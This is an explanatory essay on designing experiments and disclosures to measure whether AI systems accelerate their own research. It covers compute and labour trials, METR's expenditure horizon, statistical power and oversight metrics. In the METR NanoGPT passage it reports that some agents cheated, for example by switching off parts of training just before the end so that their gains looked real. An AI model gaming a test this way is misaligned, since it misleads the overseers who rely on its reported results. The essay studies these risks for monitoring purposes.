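Anthropic's progress sped up while its chips, staff and agents were all increasing, so it is hard to attribute the speedup to better models alone. These inputs tend to grow together because a company that gets good results from AI spends more on all of them. Separating their effects requires an experiment that changes one input while the others stay the same.

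### Varying the inputs on purpose

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from theory and historical statistics, and that experiments would now add more. Their own estimates depend heavily on assumptions. For example, under the simplest standard assumption about how labour and compute combine, the relevant return with a fixed stock of chips is r multiplied by labour's share of research spending. They guess that compute takes 59 to 75 per cent of that spending, and so put labour's share at about a third. This lowers their estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, which changes the prediction from an explosion to a slowdown.

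One proposed experiment would give groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group discovers. Another would test whether algorithms developed in small training runs still work in large ones. Other experiments would measure how much past software progress came from better data. If a large share did, an intelligence explosion would be less likely.

Cunningham and colleagues propose randomizing labour as well as compute across teams. Because this is expensive, they suggest using AI agents as the labour. An even cheaper option would be for a company to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

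The survey would probably not settle much, because doubling is too small a change. The table shows the factor by which research effort grows if only the number of researchers rises, for three values of the elasticity of substitution (how easily researchers and compute can replace each other). It uses the formula from Davidson's compute example, with equal weight on both inputs.

| Increase in researchers | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
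|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |

No manager could reliably tell a result of 1.33 from one of 1.46, but the results of a hundredfold increase in researchers would be easy to tell apart. A company can't hire that many people for a trial, but it can run 100 times as many agents for a week while keeping the number of chips for experiments fixed. This would measure the elasticity directly. Whitfill and Wu estimated it from company records and got two opposite answers.

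Random assignment also controls for ideas from outside the company, because both groups receive the same ones. Ho and Whitfill point out that language models use residual connections, which were inspired by work in computer vision, and that OpenAI often draws on academic research. A company that kept its own staff and chips constant would still benefit from everyone else's growing effort, so comparing its progress this year with last year's would be misleading.

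Some of these experiments may be impractical, because testing an algorithm at the largest scale takes enough compute for a leading training run, which few organisations have. One commenter on the forum version of the essay doubted that the plan was feasible and preferred to study what prevents AI from doing real research tasks, such as its need for many examples. Such work would help show when AI can take over the research, but not whether the returns are high enough afterwards.

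Selection effects can distort trials of how AI affects people. METR redesigned its second study of developer productivity in February 2026 because wider use of AI was causing this problem. For example, if the developers who gain most from AI refuse to work without it, a trial includes only the others.

People also change what they work on. METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value, and warns that the three can differ widely. Suppose AI cuts the time to build a data display from 20 hours to one, but doesn't help with debugging. An engineer who used to debug for 20 hours a week now debugs for ten hours and spends the other ten building ten displays. Without AI, the new week's work would take 210 hours instead of 20, a 10.5-fold uplift. The old week's work would take 20 hours with or without AI, so it shows no uplift. The gain in value depends on how useful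 the displays are.

Comparing an older model with a newer one is a better test of the second-order effect. Cunningham and colleagues ask for a randomized trial to measure the productivity gained from extra capability, the step in their calculation with the least data. Such a trial should also be easier to recruit for, since nobody has to give up AI altogether.

### Following several generations

A single successor that beats its predecessor doesn't establish a trend. Pu and colleagues observe that showing sustained improvement requires measurements over successive systems, while attributing gains to a revised improver requires a controlled comparison. An experiment could do both by saving every system and every improver, then running the saved improvers on the saved systems with the same budget for each combination.

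Suppose each improver is 40 per cent better than the last, but each new system leaves 30 per cent less to gain. The table shows how many points each improver would add.

| System to improve | Improver 1 | Improver 2 | Improver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 10 | 14 | 19.6 |
| System 2 | 7 | 9.8 | 13.7 |
| System 3 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 9.6 |

Each row tests claim (a), that a later improver does better from the same starting point. Each column shows how quickly the work gets harder for an improver that stays the same. Actual self-improvement follows the diagonal, where the gains shrink from 10 to 9.8 to 9.6. Claim (b) is false here, even though the third improver is almost twice as good as the first. If each improver were 50 per cent better than the last, the gains would be 10, 10.5 and 11, and (b) would be true.

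Existing tests fill in only parts of such a table. Anthropic's test, in which each new model speeds up the same training code, fills the top row. The main AIDE² run used a fixed improver, so it fills one column. The ignition test compared two improvers on a single system, and SICA followed only the diagonal.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* similarly concludes from its model that researchers have to estimate the recursive gain and the rising difficulty separately, over successive development cycles.

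### Measuring the cost of a fixed improvement

The points in the table could come from a benchmark that stretches some parts of the scale and has a maximum score. One way to avoid this is to measure the cost of a fixed improvement. Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality* defines capability by how much cheaper it has become to do a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard, so a fall from $1,000 to $500 counts the same as a fall from $100 to $50. It also holds the prices of chips and other resources fixed, because otherwise cheaper hardware would look like a better system. A July 2026 note by METR similarly uses the spending an agent needs to reach a given score.

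METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) compares this spending with the cost of human labor. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. Finding the horizon requires measuring how much agents and people each achieve as spending increases.

METR tried the method on NanoGPT, whose training time competitors have cut from about 45 minutes to under two. It estimated the human cost of each 1 per cent of extra speed at about $2,500, based partly on interviews with two prolific contributors, whose answers implied about 16 hours of work at $150 an hour. METR then started agents from a record set in March 2026 and spent about $10,000 on each. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric...*, the agents' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

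For $3,300, a person would deliver about 1.3 per cent. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.8, finished with about 1.5 per cent, so most of its budget produced little gain. Human contributors had put in about $250,000 of work in total. The gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR remeasured the results. Some agents also cheated, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the end, so someone has to check that each improvement is real.

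METR's criteria for a good test problem include regular progress, results that are easy to check and a close resemblance to leading AI research. Another criterion is that the starting point shouldn't already contain much work by agents, which favours an old starting point. This conflicts with the criterion that the model shouldn't know about later solutions, which favours a recent one. A test of self-improvement has to drop the criterion about agents' work. Claim (b) concerns what a new system can add after its predecessor has made the improvements within its reach, so the test should start from the point the predecessor reached.

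METR expected the horizon to become undefined once agents outperformed people at every budget. By October 2026, agents had done this on some tasks. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at experimental research, found that Claude Opus 5.5 did better than people at lower cost on four tasks. The AI's costs included model use and chips, and the experts' costs included salaries of $119 an hour. Human performance varied widely, and the result covers only the budgets tested. METR wrote that the same result across all of leading AI research would count as automated research by many definitions, but these four tasks cover only a small part of that research.

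Once comparing agents with people is no longer useful, METR suggests reporting the agents' own cost for each 1 per cent gain in efficiency, which would also be a good measure of recursive self-improvement. Suppose each of three generations of agents starts where the previous one stopped finding improvements, and the cost of each further 1 per cent falls from $2,500 to $2,200 to $1,900 across the generations. With a fixed budget and fixed prices, efficiency would grow faster with every generation. A constant cost would mean steady exponential growth, and a rising cost would mean a slowdown.

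The measure works only where researchers have agreed on a number to improve, and much of AI research has no such number. METR's version also tests agents working alone, although a person working with an agent may do better than either could alone.

### How many runs are enough

AI agents rarely do equally well twice, so each comparison needs repeated runs. A standard formula gives the number of runs per arm:

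runs per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the difference between the arms, measured in standard deviations (the typical spread between runs). The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. If d is 1, each arm needs 16 runs (15.7 rounded up). An exact calculation gives 17, because it allows for estimating the spread from the same runs.

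With three runs per arm, the ignition test had only about a one in six chance of detecting a real advantage of one standard deviation. The advantage would have to be about three standard deviations for that chance to reach 80 per cent.

Sixteen runs per arm would be expensive. The main AIDE² run took eight days for about 100 steps, so a 50-step run should take about four. The 32 runs in both arms would need about 128 days of running time, compared with 24 days for the six runs in the ignition test. Running them in parallel would save time but not money. Srikanth and colleagues add that a definitive comparison would also require testing the final agent from every run on outside benchmarks.

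Testing claim (b) takes more runs than testing claim (a). In the example with three improvers, the first adds 10 points to a system and the second adds 14 to the same system. If results have a standard deviation of 2 points, this difference is two standard deviations, and a handful of runs would reveal it. But whether (b) holds depends on whether the second improver is 40 or 50 per cent better than the first, and distinguishing a gain of 14 points from one of 15 takes 63 runs per arm.

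Following several generations multiplies the number of runs needed again. If five comparisons each have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, all five succeed only about a third of the time. Raising that to 80 per cent requires about 27 runs per arm, or 270 in total. Fitting one trend through all the results would need fewer, because every run then contributes to the same estimate.

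Experimenters can also reduce the noise. Pairing runs that start from the same saved system removes the differences between starting systems. If those differences account for half the variation, about eight pairs can replace the 32 separate runs. Pairing wouldn't have helped the ignition test, in which every run already started from the same agent. METR recommends continuous scores, such as the percentage of time saved, because they reveal differences between models with fewer runs than pass-or-fail results do.

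### Figures that companies could publish

Outside experiments can't reproduce the scale of a leading company, so better public data would help too. Cunningham and colleagues list what companies could release, including:

- the training compute of models since 2024, which would give a better estimate of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows;
- the number of researchers and engineers, by seniority;
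- spending on experimental compute and on inference for research, by area and over time;
- total research spending, with an index of how the prices of chips and labour have changed;
- what agents, people and the two together achieve on real training problems as spending rises.

The second and third items matter because research effort grows at the average rate of its inputs, weighted by spending. Suppose efficiency, staff and experimental compute each triple every year, while inference for research grows tenfold. If inference accounts for 5 per cent of spending, total effort grows 3.2-fold a year and r is 0.95. If it accounts for 30 per cent, effort grows 4.3-fold and r is 0.75.

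*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader list, with 14 metrics, many of which concern human oversight of automated research. One of the most relevant here is the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance, ideally reported for both training and running models. Others cover how researchers spend their time, how a company divides its compute between activities, and what share of research spending goes to compute.

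Most of these metrics measure how much research AI has taken over, not how much each improvement adds to the next. They can also change for unrelated reasons. For example, compute's share of spending rises when a company automates research, but also when it builds more data centres. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. If compute's share rose, researchers spent less time coding and efficiency improved faster, that would be stronger evidence of automation than any one of these changes alone.

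They also propose a trial with three groups: people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. If AI alone did best, people would no longer be adding much to those tasks. Adding an AI-only group costs little where a benchmark already has results from human experts. Comparing such trials from year to year is harder because the participants differ in skill.

Companies may not want competitors to see how they use their chips. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish only totals for the industry. This could solve part of the problem with the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic.

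### Results that would count, and results that would mislead

The best evidence for (b) would be gains that stopped shrinking over several generations, in tests with equal budgets, fixed prices and enough repetitions. The costs should include the search for each new improver. For (c), this pattern would have to continue over many generations without more compute or staff. Self-sustaining acceleration would also require the cost of each further 1 per cent gain to keep falling.

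The same experiment could count against (b) if gains kept shrinking while the system still had plenty of room to improve. That evidence would be strong if removing obvious shortages made no difference. If a hundredfold increase in agents barely sped up progress on a fixed supply of chips, that would also be evidence against a software explosion, since most models of one rely on more or better AI labour.

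A one-off speed-up could look like runaway growth in a comparison of progress before and after automation. When a company first gives agents its backlog of untested ideas, it may make a year's progress in a month. The slowdown would be visible only in the later doublings, each of which would take longer than the one before. The earlier example of a tenfold speed-up with r at 0.7 had the same pattern.

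Genuine self-amplification can also be temporary. In Burtsev's model, research becomes twice as hard each time the remaining distance to the ceiling halves. Suppose a system's reproduction number starts at 1.5 and the benefit from AI research stays the same. The number falls to 1 when the system is a third of the way to the ceiling, and to 0.75 halfway there. Experiments at the start and at the halfway point would therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether the system is self-amplifying. A new type of AI model could then raise the ceiling and restart self-amplification.

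A temporary bottleneck could look like evidence against the effect. Suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 6 per cent, but slow human review lets only 40 per cent of that gain through, and rising difficulty takes away 3 per cent. The reproduction number is 0.4 × 6 ÷ 3 = 0.8, so the feedback dies out. If the company automates enough of the review to let 60 per cent through, the number rises to 1.2. An experiment can check for this by removing the suspected bottleneck in one group and leaving it in the other.

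### What the missing evidence implies

Failing to find an effect is strong evidence against it only if the test would probably have detected it. Suppose someone thinks a discovered agent is equally likely to be one standard deviation better at improving other agents or no better, and a test with three runs per arm finds no significant difference. This test would miss such an advantage about 84 per cent of the time, so the probability of an advantage should fall only from 50 to 47 per cent. If the test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting the advantage, the same result should lower the probability to 17 per cent.

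So the lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence against small or moderate effects. It is stronger evidence against large ones, because even three runs per arm would probably reveal an advantage of three standard deviations. The shrinking gains in CoEvoBench, by contrast, are direct evidence against (b) for the systems in that benchmark.

The published record is also selective. METR notes that reports of AI's contributions to optimisation problems favour successes, which makes the agents look better than they are. Companies, on the other hand, may keep their strongest evidence of acceleration private, and outsiders can't tell which bias is larger.

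If the feedback is strong, waiting for a clear demonstration leaves less time to respond. In the earlier example with r at 1.43, each doubling of efficiency takes about 81 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, five doublings take about 15 months and multiply efficiency by 32. Someone who waited for all five before accepting the trend would have only five and a half months before efficiency rose another 32-fold. For comparison, METR's investigation of Anthropic took almost three months from start to publication.

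Feedback just above the threshold would be very hard to detect, but its effects would build up slowly, which would leave more time. The danger is that the feedback could strengthen in the meantime. METR also describes faster capability growth as a lagging measure, because it appears only after a company has built the better model.

Tests of the separate links could give an earlier warning. Cunningham and colleagues want researchers to keep estimating the strength of the whole loop and extrapolate when it might pass 1, which they call arguably the most important empirical exercise on the question. Companies and governments could decide in advance to act on evidence well short of (c), such as two successive generations in which further improvements got easier with compute and staff held fixed. They would sometimes act on a false alarm, especially if the tests had only three runs per arm.
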